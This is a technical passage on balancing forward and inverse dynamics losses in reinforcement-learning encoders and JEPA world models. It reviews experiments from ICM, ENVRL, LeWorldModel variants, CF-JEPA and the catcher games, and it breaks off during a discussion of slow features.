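Suppose an ICM-style agent with four actions trains its encoder on both losses. Early in training, its inverse loss is $\ln 4 = 1.386$, the loss of a uniform guess, and its forward loss is 2.0. With $\beta = 0.2$, the weighted inverse loss is $0.8 \times 1.386 = 1.11$ and the weighted forward loss is $0.2 \times 2.0 = 0.40$. The table shows how these numbers change if $\beta$ stays the same but another part of the set-up changes.

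| Set-up | Inverse term | Forward term |
|---|---|---|
| Four actions, 288 features | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| 14 actions | 2.11 | 0.40 |
| Images of 84 × 84 pixels, giving 1,152 features | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| Forward error averaged over the features instead of summed | 1.11 | 0.0014 |
| All features ten times smaller | 1.11 | 0.004 |

The inverse loss grows with the number of actions, because a uniform guess among $n$ actions has a loss of $\ln n$. ICM's agents had four actions in Doom and 14 in Super Mario Bros., which gives losses of about 1.4 and 2.6 nats. For the poking robot, the loss of a uniform guess is $\ln 400 + \ln 36 + \ln 11$, or about 12 nats. With continuous actions, the size of the loss depends on the units. Recording a motor command in centimetres rather than metres multiplies a squared inverse loss by 10,000.

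When the forward loss is summed over features, it depends on how many there are. Doubling the height and width of the images gives four times as many features from the same convolutional layers and, if each feature is as hard to predict as before, four times the loss. Averaging over features removes this dependence, but with 288 features, switching from a sum to an average has the same effect as dividing the loss weight by 288. Papers differ in which convention they use, so copying a weight from one to another can be a mistake even when the architecture is the same.

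The last row matters most because the encoder can shrink the features this way during training, just as it can with only a forward loss. Dividing all the features by ten cuts the forward loss from 2.0 to 0.02. The inverse model can compensate by multiplying its input weights by ten, which leaves its predictions and loss unchanged. The forward model can make a similar adjustment. The total loss then falls by almost 0.4 without any real improvement.

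More generally, if the encoder multiplies its features by $c$ and the two models adjust, the total becomes

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{inv}} + \beta c^2 L_{\text{fwd}}$$

With $c = 0.1$, a forward weight of 0.2 has the same effect as a weight of 0.002 at the original scale. As $c$ approaches zero, the forward term disappears while the inverse term stays the same. In principle, the combined loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to the loss of the inverse model alone, whatever the value of $\beta$, and the forward loss no longer affects which features are preferred. Real training usually stops well short of this, because optimisers take limited steps and many also apply weight decay, which penalises the inverse model's growing weights. The influence of the forward loss therefore depends on the optimiser settings and weight decay as well as on $\beta$.

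A loss's effect on the encoder depends on its gradient, so the size of the loss is also only a rough guide to that effect. Irreducible loss, such as the loss at the corridor's wall, can keep the inverse term large even when the encoder has nothing more to learn from it.

The best weight can vary widely. Ivashkov and colleagues used the same encoder architecture in four environments and chose inverse weights ranging from 0.1 to 30.

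### Keeping the two losses in balance

Normalising the features before computing the forward loss removes the loss's dependence on their scale. If the agent divides each feature by its standard deviation over recent data, shrinking all the features by a factor of ten leaves the forward term in the example at 0.40, because the standard deviations shrink by the same factor. The variance penalties and SIGReg also fix the scale, and the cosine similarity in SPR does not depend on it.

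A weaker measure is to bound the features. In their simplest experiments, with coloured dots on a white background, Ivashkov and colleagues kept every feature between −1 and 1 and scaled the actions to the same range. The same inverse weight of 10 worked for worlds with two, four and six action dimensions. This is only suggestive, because the worlds were very similar and there was no comparison without the scaling. An upper bound also doesn't stop features from shrinking.

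Another approach is to give each loss its own block of features. The inverse loss might train the first 144 features and the forward loss the other 144, with the policy receiving both. The losses then conflict only in the layers the blocks share. But the inverse loss no longer keeps the forward block from collapsing, so that block needs another safeguard. Splitting the features also loses the benefit that Agrawal and colleagues found with little data, which depended on the forward loss constraining the same features the inverse model used.

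Gradient balancing adjusts the weights during training. At each update, the agent measures the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the encoder's parameters, then rescales the losses so that the gradients are equal in size or in a fixed ratio. If the features shrink tenfold, the forward loss's gradient on the layers before the shrinkage falls by a factor of 100, and balancing restores it. But once the inverse model is as good as it can be, its remaining gradient is mostly noise from the batch, which balancing would amplify. Balancing also doesn't help when the two gradients point in opposite directions.

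Levine and colleagues used a cruder version of the same idea in the periodic mazes by limiting how often the forward loss updated the encoder.

Leaving the encoder untrained also avoids the choice of weights. With fixed random features, the scale cannot drift and only the forward model has to learn. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, which covers 54 environments, reports that random features were sufficient for curiosity in many popular game benchmarks, although learned features appeared to generalise better. For exploration, the exact balance of the losses that train the encoder may therefore often matter less than it seems, but a policy that has to act on the features is likely to need better ones.

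### What happens without one of the losses

Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018), in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, trained an encoder on reward-free data from a random policy, froze it, and trained a policy on its features. They combined the forward and inverse losses with a third loss for a decoder that reconstructed the current observation and the predicted next one. In their mazes, the initial weights were 100 for the decoder loss, 10 for the inverse loss and 1 for the latent forward loss. The forward weight then rose steadily to 10, matching the inverse weight.

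To find out which parts mattered, they removed the forward model, the inverse model or both. The table gives the average reward over five runs for two simulated robots, Swimmer and Ant, and for the maze.

| Training of the encoder | Swimmer | Ant | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 68 | 508 | 8.14 |
| Without the forward model | 25.9 | 281 | 6.04 |
| Without the inverse model | 4.48 | 80.5 | −0.86 |
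| Autoencoder only | −3.3 | 37.5 | −0.85 |

Both models helped in all three environments, but removing the inverse model did more harm than removing the forward model. In the maze, the forward model without the inverse model was no better than a plain autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the inverse model prevents degenerate solutions. Complete collapse probably doesn't explain the poor maze result, though, because the decoder also guards against it.

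The observations in these tests were joint angles, velocities and positions for the robots, and a grid of symbols for the maze. They already contained what the policy needed in a compact form, and for the robots the encoder increased the number of values to 200. The differences between the rows may therefore depend more on how easily a policy could use the information than on whether the encoder kept it. A policy trained directly on Swimmer's observations scored 55.4, better than every encoder in the table except the one trained with all the losses. On Ant, the direct policy scored 24.3, lower than even the autoencoder.

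Removing a loss is also a coarse way to study its weight. It shows that zero was too low, but not whether 1, 10 or 100 would have been best.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pretraining with learning the dynamics and the policy at the same time. Pretraining was much better on three of four robots, with rewards of 68 against 19.8 on Swimmer, 508 against 54 on Ant and 869 against 241 on HalfCheetah. The two methods were about equal on Hopper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simultaneous training is unstable because the data change as the policy improves, and the policy's inputs change as the encoder learns. Changing the weights of the two prediction losses would not remove this problem, but pretraining does if the random policy has explored enough of the environment.

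### Language-model agents and weights that decay

*ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added both forward and inverse prediction to the training of large language model agents that act by writing text commands. In the forward task, called state prediction, the model receives the current observation and the action and must write the next observation. In the inverse task, it receives two consecutive observations and must pick the action from a shuffled list of those that were available. The model also sees the two most recent observations and actions from earlier in the episode.

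Here the same network acts and makes both predictions, so there is no separate encoder. Both targets are recorded text, so the network can't make the losses artificially small by collapsing or shrinking its features. Both losses are cross-entropies over pieces of text. Wang and colleagues found that tuning the two weights separately made little difference, so they used the same weight for both tasks.

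The remaining conflict is with reward. A high weight helps the model to learn about its environment early in training but distracts it from the task later. Wang and colleagues therefore reduced both weights over the course of training with a cosine schedule:

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{\lambda_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the total number of training steps. With $\lambda_0 = 0.2$, the weight is about 0.17 after a quarter of the training, 0.10 halfway through, 0.03 after three quarters and zero at the end.

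They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5 on two benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. The reward came at the end of each episode. They used two learning algorithms, GRPO and GiGPO. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. GiGPO assigns credit to individual steps more precisely.

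The next table shows success rates in per cent for different starting weights, using GRPO.

| Starting weight | 1.5B, ALFWorld | 1.5B, WebShop | 7B, ALFWorld | 7B, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward only) | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| 0.1 | 76.3 | 64.9 | 81.9 | 68.6 |
| 0.2 | 77.4 | 67.0 | 80.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.4 | 72.3 | 57.8 | 78.7 | 66.2 |

Wang and colleagues describe the method as relatively robust to weights between 0.1 and 0.2, which is a narrow range. For the smaller model, doubling the best weight to 0.4 removed nearly all of the gain on WebShop and pushed performance on ALFWorld below the baseline. The larger model did best with a lower weight, which they attribute to its greater prior knowledge of such environments. The best weight therefore varied with model size, even though feature scale was not a problem here.

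The gains on ALFWorld and the 7B model's gain on WebShop are uncertain, because success rates varied by a similar amount, about 2 to 5 percentage points, between the three training runs. The smaller model's 10-point gain on WebShop is more convincing. The main comparison also reports 80.4% rather than 81.9% for the 7B model on ALFWorld. The weights were chosen because they had the best success rates in this table, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

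The ablations on the smaller model show what each task contributed. All the weights decay except in the fourth row.

| Training | ALFWorld, GRPO | WebShop, GRPO | ALFWorld, GiGPO | WebShop, GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.8 | 56.8 | 86.7 | 67.4 |
| With state prediction | 73.5 | 64.5 | 89.3 | 71.4 |
| With the inverse task | 71.9 | 66.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| With both, fixed weights | 74.2 | 62.8 | 88.5 | 71.1 |
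| With both, decaying weights | 77.4 | 67.0 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

On ALFWorld, the inverse task on its own was no better than reward alone. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the observations there implicitly contain the action. If the text after an action already indicates what the agent did, the inverse task is too easy, because a language model can identify the action without learning much about the environment. WebShop's web pages are noisier, and the inverse task helped slightly more there than state prediction did.

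On WebShop, using both tasks with fixed weights did worse than using either one with a decaying weight, so the schedule mattered at least as much as the choice of task. A linear schedule did slightly worse than the cosine one, possibly because it reduces the weights sooner.

The method adds little time to each update because it reuses transitions the agent has already collected. The additional losses took 1.6 seconds per update, compared with 154.6 seconds for interacting with the environment. On average, the agents reached the final success rate of reward-only training after 68.5% of the training steps. Some were slightly behind at the start, when the prediction weights were high.

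Wang and colleagues also tested the agents, without further training, in ALFWorld rooms with unfamiliar layouts and types of object. The prediction tasks raised the success rate there by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model and algorithm. With GRPO, for instance, the smaller model's success rate rose from 61.2% to 64.4%.

The prediction tasks improved the agents' success in both familiar and unfamiliar rooms, but did not generally reduce the drop between the two. The drop was larger with the prediction tasks in three of the four combinations of model and algorithm. The smaller model's success fell by 11.6 points when it had trained on reward alone, and by 13.0 points when it had also trained on prediction.

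The results were similar for question answering with a search tool. A model with 3 billion parameters was trained on two sets of questions and tested on seven, including those two. Adding the prediction tasks to GiGPO raised its average score from 43.3 to 45.2 across all seven sets, and by 1.8 points on the five it had not trained on. In both experiments, reward trained the same network throughout and the kind of task stayed the same. The experiments therefore tested the policy in new situations, but did not test whether what the model learned from prediction would help with a different goal.

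## Action prediction as a guard against collapse in world models

A world model consists of an encoder and a forward model that a planner uses to predict the results of actions. LeWorldModel protects its encoder from collapse by matching the latent states to a Gaussian distribution. An inverse loss can replace the Gaussian matching. It rules out complete collapse but protects only information that helps identify the action, and a planner may need more.

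### One extra loss

The sensorimotor world model of Ivashkov and colleagues learns from recordings without reward. Its loss is

$$L = \|f(z_t,a_t) - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|g(z_t,z_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2$$

where $f$ is the forward model, $g$ the inverse model and $\lambda$ the weight of the inverse loss. Both errors train the encoder, with no stop-gradient, target network or variance penalty. The planner later uses only the encoder and the forward model.

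If the encoder maps every observation to the same latent state, the best the inverse model can do is predict the average action, and its loss equals the variance of the actions, $V$. If the trained model's inverse loss is below $V$, the latent states must differ in a way that carries information about the action, so the encoder cannot have collapsed completely.

Whether training reaches such a solution depends partly on $\lambda$. A constant encoder has a total loss of $\lambda V$. An encoder with forward error $F$ and inverse error $I$ does better only if

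$$F < \lambda\,(V - I)$$

If $V - I = 0.4$ and $F = 0.1$, the constant encoder has the lower loss at $\lambda = 0.1$ and the higher loss at $\lambda = 5$. The encoder could always satisfy the inequality by shrinking its features, which lowers $F$, but very small features are already close to collapse.

Partial collapse is still possible. Suppose a robot has two motors, each with an action variance of 1, so the best constant guess has an inverse loss of 2. An encoder that records only the first motor's effects can reduce this loss to 1 while discarding the second motor's effects entirely.

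### What two perfect losses guarantee

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, prove a stronger result for a related design. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts latent states instead of pixels. In their design, an auxiliary network also predicts some quantity $p(o)$, such as the reward, from the latent state of a single observation. If the environment is deterministic and the forward and auxiliary losses are both exactly zero, the encoder must give two observations different latent states whenever $p$ differs between them now or would differ after the same sequence of actions.

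Two observations with different values of $p$ cannot have the same latent state, because the auxiliary network cannot give two outputs for one input. The proof then works backwards to earlier observations. Suppose that $p$ differs only after the agent moves right twice. If the two starting observations had the same latent state, the forward model would predict the same latent state for both after each move. With zero forward loss, those predictions are correct, so the two final observations would also share a latent state, which is impossible because their values of $p$ differ.

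Yu and colleagues tested this on images of zero to eight objects, where the actions add or remove one object and the reward is 1 only when there are four. The reward is 0 for both two and three objects, but adding one object produces a reward only when there are three. The theorem therefore predicts at least nine distinct latent states, although the reward has only two values. Training on both the forward and reward losses gave nine clusters, while the forward loss alone gave one and the reward loss alone gave roughly three.

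The guarantee is one-sided, because nothing forces the encoder to merge equivalent observations. The clusters sometimes spread into large blobs during training, and the published plots show them at their most compact. With limited data, the guarantee covers only differences that show up in the recordings, and a difference between two observations can show up only if the same action was recorded from both.

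Ivashkov and colleagues describe their inverse loss as an instance of this design, but the theorem does not apply to it directly, because an action depends on two observations and $p$ depends on one. In the ring of six states, for example, an encoder that merges opposite states has zero inverse loss. Its forward loss can also be zero, because action 1 always leads from $i$ to $j$, from $j$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $i$. But a planner using this encoder cannot distinguish the goal $s_1$ from $s_4$.

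Part of the argument carries over. If the inverse loss is zero, two different actions taken from the same observation must lead to different latent states. If the forward loss is also zero, two observations must have different latent states whenever the same sequence of actions leads from them to two such outcomes. But the inverse loss cannot reach zero if a wall makes two actions have the same outcome, so in many environments even this weaker guarantee holds only approximately.

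### Dots and triangles

In the simplest test world of Ivashkov and colleagues, each action moves a coloured dot on a white image by a chosen distance in two dimensions. The encoder outputs 64 features, but nearly all their variance lay along two directions. The encoder mapped a square grid of dot positions to a nearly square grid of latent states. Each action also shifted the latent state by roughly the same amount wherever the dot was, although no term in the loss requires this.

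They then changed what the actions control:

| World | Controllable dimensions |
|---|---|
| Two dots that move independently | 4 |
| Two dots that move together | 2 |
| One controlled dot and one random dot | 2 |
| Two independent dots, a pair that moves together and a random dot | 6 |

In every world, the number of directions with substantial variance matched the number of controllable dimensions, and the encoder ignored the random dot. Each action also had as many values as there were controllable dimensions, so the experiment does not show what happens to things the agent affects only indirectly, such as a block it can push. With $\lambda = 0$, the encoder for the single dot collapsed, giving every position essentially the same latent state.

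Another experiment kept the images the same and changed only the actions. The images showed a triangle that moved and turned, and a decoder trained afterwards reconstructed them from the frozen features. When the actions controlled both position and rotation, the reconstruction was a sharp triangle. When they controlled only position and the triangle turned at random, the reconstruction was a round blur in the right place. With no actions, the encoder collapsed. The information in the features therefore depends on which actions the recordings contain, and the second encoder's features would not support a later goal such as "point the triangle upwards".

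### Planning to goals 25 steps away

The planning tests used TwoRoom, Push-T and two robot-arm tasks. In Reacher, a two-link arm moves to a target pose, and in OGBench-Cube, a robot gripper moves a cube. The start and goal images came from the same held-out episode, 25 steps apart, and the planner had 50 steps to reach the goal. The exact images were new, but the rooms, objects and dynamics were the same as in the training data.

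The sensorimotor model roughly matched the Gaussian regulariser on the first three tasks and beat it on Cube, with 84% success against 59%. Both did much better than a model trained on the forward loss alone, although that model had usually not collapsed completely. A linear probe on its features recovered the gripper's position on Cube with an $R^2$ of 0.902, but the agent's position on Push-T with an $R^2$ of only 0.293.

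The result on Cube is less impressive than it looks. Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, report that a random policy succeeds on 48% of these goals because many episodes start almost solved. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, found that success on Cube did not change when they hid the scene or pointed the camera away from the robot. The actions directly specify how the gripper should move, so the planner needs a good latent state for the goal but hardly needs one for the current image. Byrd and colleagues also quote 74% success for the original LeWorldModel on this task. The version that Ivashkov and colleagues trained for comparison used a shorter history of frames, which may explain part of the difference.

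The choice of weights may also have favoured the sensorimotor model. In a sweep with one trained model per value, $\lambda = 0.1$ was best for TwoRoom but reduced planning on Reacher to nearly random performance. Ivashkov and colleagues used the sweep to choose $\lambda$ for each task, based on planning success at the same 25-step distance. They chose 0.1 for TwoRoom, 5 for Reacher, 30 for Push-T and 1 for Cube, but gave the Gaussian regulariser a weight of 0.09 on every task.

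As goals moved farther away, the sensorimotor model's success rate stayed nearly constant on TwoRoom and Cube, while the Gaussian version's fell sharply on TwoRoom and stayed below the sensorimotor model's on Cube. Both did worse on Push-T. Boylan and Hokamp separately tested TwoRoom with goals 100 steps away and a limit of 150 steps to reach them. The success rate was only 28% with a squared inverse loss and 17% with the Gaussian regulariser.

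In linear probes on Push-T, the sensorimotor features represented the agent's position slightly better than the Gaussian version's features did ($R^2$ of 0.993 against 0.954), but they represented the block's orientation less well (0.664 against 0.931). A nonlinear probe narrowed the orientation gap to 0.882 against 0.987, so the sensorimotor features contained some orientation information that the linear probe could not recover. The inverse loss does little to make the encoder record orientation precisely, because the agent's own movement already shows which action it took, and the agent turns the block only when it touches it.

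### Reliability across training runs

Boylan and Hokamp compared the guards more closely by changing only the loss and training each model three times. They gave the squared inverse loss the same weight on all tasks. They also tested a contrastive inverse loss, in which the inverse model must pick the true action from all the actions in the training batch. A constant encoder can do no better than chance at this, as with a contrastive forward loss.

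| Planning success (%) | Gaussian | Squared inverse | Contrastive inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 85.5 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| Reacher | 68.8 | 31.0 | 68.3 |
| Push-T | 93.2 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Cube | 66.2 | 79.3 | 78.8 |

The average of 31.0% on Reacher comes from one good run, at 68%, and two that collapsed, at 11.5% and 13.5%, even though Boylan and Hokamp had chosen the weight on that task. They suggest that many sequences of arm movements end in similar poses, so even a good encoder cannot reduce the squared loss far below that of a constant guess. In the inequality above, this means $V - I$ is small. With the contrastive loss, which used the same weight throughout, no run collapsed.

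Neither inverse loss fixed the problem with the block. Linear probes recovered its orientation with an $R^2$ of about 0.51 with either loss, compared with 0.79 with the Gaussian regulariser, which also led to better planning on Push-T.

The loss of information was more severe in a puzzle with a grid of buttons, where pressing different buttons produces nearly identical changes. The contrastive model's features contained no linearly readable information about the buttons' settings, while the Gaussian features gave an $R^2$ of about 0.98. Planning succeeded 34% of the time with the contrastive model and 50% with the Gaussian one, although each figure comes from a single training run. In a scene with a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube, the contrastive loss did better, with 80% success compared with 58% for the Gaussian regulariser and about 52% for a random policy.

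*Delta-JEPA* (2026) changes the inverse model's input instead of its loss. An inverse model given both latent states can use anything in them that correlates with the action, such as the lamp the human operator in the corridor responds to. *Delta-JEPA* predicts the action from the difference $z_{t+1} - z_t$, which removes cues that stay the same between the two images.

### Directions along which errors grow

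The Gaussian regulariser controls how latent states are distributed, but not what information they contain. For example, *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) reports that on a version of Cube with random backgrounds, the regulariser did not preserve differences between states within the same environment. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) likewise argues that remedies based on variance or the overall distribution can miss a selective loss of information about the dynamics.

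Such a loss is most serious in unstable systems, where small errors grow unless the controller corrects them; the standard example is a pole balanced on a moving cart. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear systems of the form $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Ba_t$, where $x_t$ is the physical state. An unstable mode is a direction in which deviations grow when no action is taken. The paper proves that a controller which receives only latent states can stabilise the system if and only if the encoder preserves every direction in which deviations do not die out on their own.

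One of their examples has an unstable coordinate $u$ and a stable coordinate $s$. Apart from a rotation of the axes, it is

$$u_{t+1} = 1.25\,u_t + a_t \qquad s_{t+1} = 0.85\,s_t + 0.6\,a_t$$

An encoder that records only $s$ allows perfect forward prediction, because $u$ never affects $s$. If $s$ has a Gaussian distribution in the data, the encoder can also satisfy the regulariser perfectly by rescaling $s$. But the controller then cannot detect a deviation in $u$, which becomes 87 times larger in 20 steps if uncorrected.

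A one-step inverse loss does not solve the problem here either. The inverse model can calculate the action exactly from $s$ alone, as $(s_{t+1} - 0.85\,s_t)/0.6$. Toso and colleagues therefore use endpoint inverse dynamics, which predicts all $H$ actions between two latent states $H$ steps apart. With $H = 2$,

$$s_{t+2} = 0.7225\,s_t + 0.51\,a_t + 0.6\,a_{t+1}$$

This is one equation with two unknown actions, so $s$ alone no longer determines them. Recording $u$ as well gives a second equation, and the two equations together determine both actions.

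The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose some sequence of actions could move the system in a direction that the encoder discards. Adding that sequence to any other would leave the final latent state unchanged, so the inverse model could not recover both the original sequence and the sum. Therefore, if the inverse model recovers every sequence exactly, the encoder must preserve every direction that actions can reach within $H$ steps.

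The theorem requires a linear system, zero inverse loss and actions that vary freely in the data. The number of action values to recover also cannot exceed the number of features or the dimension of the physical state. A second theorem helps to explain what happens when the features cannot hold everything. As $H$ grows, the effects of early actions build up along unstable directions and fade along stable ones, so the unstable directions come to account for most of the difference that actions make.

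The experiments used simulated robots, and the model predicted three model steps ahead. The encoder received images and physical measurements such as joint angles. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, one controller used a feedback rule derived from a linear approximation of the forward model near the upright position. Another searched over action sequences and replanned at every step. The table also gives the average distance walked by Walker2D, a two-legged robot controlled by a similar search.

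| Training | CartPole, feedback rule | CartPole, search | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction, Gaussian | 0% | 100% | 0.06 m |
| Multi-step prediction, Gaussian | 0% | 100% | 0.66 m |
| One-step prediction, endpoint inverse | 100% | 100% | 9.15 m |
| True simulator instead of a learned model | 100% | 100% | 14.43 m |

The feedback rule failed completely with the Gaussian models, as the theory suggests it could. But the search succeeded with them, which shows that they had kept enough information to balance the pole. Their forward model was inaccurate near the upright position, which is a milder fault than a missing direction. The results come from ten trials per model and one training seed, and the search on Walker2D started from a trained policy's actions.

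It is also unclear how much of the gain came from predicting the whole sequence. For CartPole encoders trained from scratch, Toso and colleagues report the one-step inverse loss only when combined with a multi-step one, and that combination also reached 100% with the feedback rule. In the planning tasks, each step of the sensorimotor world model spans five simulator steps, so its "one-step" inverse model already predicts five consecutive actions from the states before and after them.

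On PointMaze, a navigation task without unstable modes, all the models trained from scratch reached at least 90% with the search. The new loss therefore seems to do little harm where the theory gives no reason to use it. However, with a small trainable network added to a frozen image encoder, endpoint prediction produced a working CartPole feedback rule for iBOT but not for DINOv2. Near the upright position, DINOv2 turned small physical movements into changes in its features more than 20 times as large.

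### Splitting the latent state

In the dot worlds, an encoder trained on both losses ignored what the agent could not control. CF-JEPA, the model of Byrd and colleagues, instead reserves a place for it. The encoder outputs 128 controllable features $z^c$ and 64 uncontrollable features $z^u$, and four losses train them:

- A forward loss predicts each block from its own previous value. Only the forward model for $z^c$ receives the action.
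- An inverse loss predicts the action from $z^c$ before and after it.
- An adversarial loss trains a second inverse model on $z^u$ and reverses its gradient when it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the action hard to predict from that block.
- The Gaussian regulariser from LeWorldModel keeps both blocks from collapsing.

The planner compares only $z^c$ with the goal. Like the theory of multi-step inverse models, the design assumes that the uncontrollable part of the world never affects the controllable part. A person working beside the robot would violate this assumption.

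To test robustness, Byrd and colleagues added coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image without covering the task. They trained and tested all the models with these distractors. The baseline results without distractors come from the original papers.

| Success (%) | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, no distractors | 86 | 66 | 61 |
| Reacher, two rectangles | 7 | 10 | 48 |
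| Push-T, no distractors | 96 | 83 | 78 |
| Push-T, two rectangles | 1 | 86 | 87 |
| Cube, no distractors | 74 | 84 | 81 |
| Cube, two rectangles | 42 | 84 | 85 |
| TwoRoom, no distractors | 87 | 99 | 95 |
| TwoRoom, two rectangles | 33 | 98 | 95 |

With two rectangles, the sensorimotor model's features collapsed only on Reacher, where the arm is thin and fills little of the image. Their participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the features effectively use, fell from 3.7 to its minimum of 1. LeWorldModel's ratio fell from 48.2 to 2.2, and CF-JEPA's from 42.3 to 12.9.

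On other tasks, the success rates of the two inverse methods diverged when there were more rectangles. On Push-T with 64 rectangles, the sensorimotor model succeeded in 27% of trials and CF-JEPA in 57%. On TwoRoom with 32 rectangles, they succeeded in 46% and 82%, respectively. Their success rates on Cube stayed close even with 128 rectangles, but that task hardly depends on the current image.

Byrd and colleagues therefore added a task in which a robot arm carries a cube to a target. The actions set the arm's joint positions, so the planner has to work out the arm's pose from the image. With 16 rectangles and a tolerance of 6 cm, CF-JEPA reached 83% and the sensorimotor model 79%. At 2 cm, CF-JEPA reached 35% and the sensorimotor model 22%, though CF-JEPA's results varied considerably between training runs.

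Splitting the features can also hurt performance. CF-JEPA did better on Push-T with distractors than without them. Byrd and colleagues suggest that the plain version of the task contains nothing uncontrollable, so the Gaussian regulariser fills $z^u$ with information about the block, which the planner doesn't use. Consistent with this, the $R^2$ for predicting the block's position from $z^c$ was about 0.1 higher after training with distractors. The model trained with distractors also scored 87% when tested without them.

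The comparison does not show that the split made CF-JEPA robust, because CF-JEPA also combines an inverse loss with the Gaussian regulariser, and no baseline has both without the split. The sensorimotor model kept the loss weights that Ivashkov and colleagues had chosen for images without distractors, and a higher weight might have prevented its collapse on Reacher.

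## What the features leave out and when that costs reward

CF-JEPA plans with only the controllable features, which works when the goal is a position for the robot or for something it can move. Planning this way would fail for a car at a traffic light, because the car can't control the light but has to obey it. Whether the missing information matters therefore depends on the reward.

### Sufficient for which rewards?

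Rakelly and colleagues call a representation sufficient for a set of reward functions if, for every reward in the set, it never gives the same features to two states whose optimal action values differ. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values from experience, can then find the best policy from the features. A weaker condition requires only that states with the same features have the same optimal policy. Under this condition, the features can express the best policy, but Q-learning may fail to find it.

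Suppose the robot in the corridor loses 0.1 reward for every step with the lamp on until it reaches the rightmost tile. Moving right is best whether or not the lamp is on, so an encoder that leaves out the lamp meets the weaker condition. But the encoder isn't sufficient, because the action values depend on the lamp.

Rakelly and colleagues call a training objective sufficient if every encoder that maximises it is sufficient. They compare three objectives, each based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

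$$J_{\text{fwd}} = I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) \qquad J_{\text{state}} = I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t) \qquad J_{\text{inv}} = I(A_t; Z_{t+1} | Z_t)$$

Forward information, $J_{\text{fwd}}$, is sufficient for every reward function that depends only on the state. The latent state and action can't contain more information about the next state than the full current state and action do, so an encoder that reaches the maximum keeps everything relevant to the next state. Later rewards depend on the present only through the next state, so the encoder also keeps everything relevant to the return. The proof assumes that the data cover every state and that the model fits them exactly.

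The result can fail if the reward also depends on the action. Suppose one of two buttons, chosen at random, gives a reward, and a light shows which one. The light doesn't help predict the next state, so the encoder may drop it, but the agent needs it to choose a button.

State-only information, $J_{\text{state}}$, is not sufficient. In the counterexample, two states lead to the same two next states, but with the actions swapped. If the behaviour policy chooses both actions equally often, both states have the same next-state distribution, so the encoder can alias them without reducing $J_{\text{state}}$. But only one of the next states earns a reward, and reaching it requires a different action from each state, so aliasing cuts the return from 1.0 to 0.5. In the four-state example, policy-averaged prediction failed to distinguish the members of each pair for the same reason.

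Inverse information, $J_{\text{inv}}$, is not sufficient either. In the counterexample, the representation aliases two states that have equal immediate rewards but require different actions to reach a high reward. For example, suppose a falling fruit is on the left or the right with equal probability, and a paddle in the middle moves left or right at random. The table gives the information in bits for two encoders that both distinguish all four outcomes after the move.

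| Before the move, the encoder | Forward | State-only | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the fruit's side | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves out the fruit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The inverse model identifies the action from where the paddle went, so encoding the fruit's position doesn't help it. But a policy without that position will catch the fruit only half the time. The return in the counterexample falls by half, from 1.0 to 0.5.

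Adding immediate reward prediction to the inverse objective doesn't fix this. The reward before the move is zero wherever the fruit is, so the encoder can predict it without recording which side the fruit is on. Adding a forward loss would make the encoder record the side, because the forward model needs it to predict whether a move will end in a catch. This is the mechanism behind Yu and colleagues' theorem on combined forward and reward losses.

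### The catcher experiments

Rakelly and colleagues tested these predictions in their fruit-catching game, *catcher*. The agent gains reward for a catch and loses reward for a miss, and each episode ends after one fruit. They trained a separate encoder with each objective on 50,000 transitions from a uniform random policy, then froze each encoder and trained a policy on its 256 features. The forward and state-only objectives used contrastive losses.

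Policies using the inverse features learned more slowly and reached a lower final return than those using the forward features. A decoder trained on the frozen inverse features also located the fruit poorly.

In a variant called *catcher-grip*, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action controls the gripper, so its current state doesn't help predict its next state unless the action is known. As the theory predicts, whether the gripper was open could be decoded from the state-only features with only about chance accuracy. The best the policy could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. Forward features worked in both games, and policies trained on them did at least as well as agents trained from images on reward alone.

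The differences grew when ten coloured circles were added to the background and moved to new random positions at every step. Inverse features then failed in both games, and agents trained on reward alone also did poorly. Rakelly and colleagues suggest that when an objective doesn't require the encoder to represent the fruit, the encoder may represent the background instead.

They also trained value networks on the frozen features to match nearly optimal action values. The insufficient features still led to worse policies, yet the average value error was about the same for all objectives. Small errors in a few important states can change which action looks best, so a low average value error is weak evidence that features are sufficient.

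### When predictable detail crowds out the task

Forward information is sufficient because it keeps everything predictable, including things that don't matter. In *catcher*, forward features still worked when the background circles bounced around the screen instead of appearing at random. But Rakelly and colleagues warn that if the representation has limited capacity, it could encode a more complex moving background instead of the fruit.

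In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) report a case where the features encoded a simpler background instead of the only moving object. Their images showed a dot that moved by the distance given in each action. The background was random noise or a photograph, and it either changed at every step or stayed fixed for all 17 steps of a sequence. They trained the forward model on a million sequences, then used a linear probe to recover the dot's position from its predictions.
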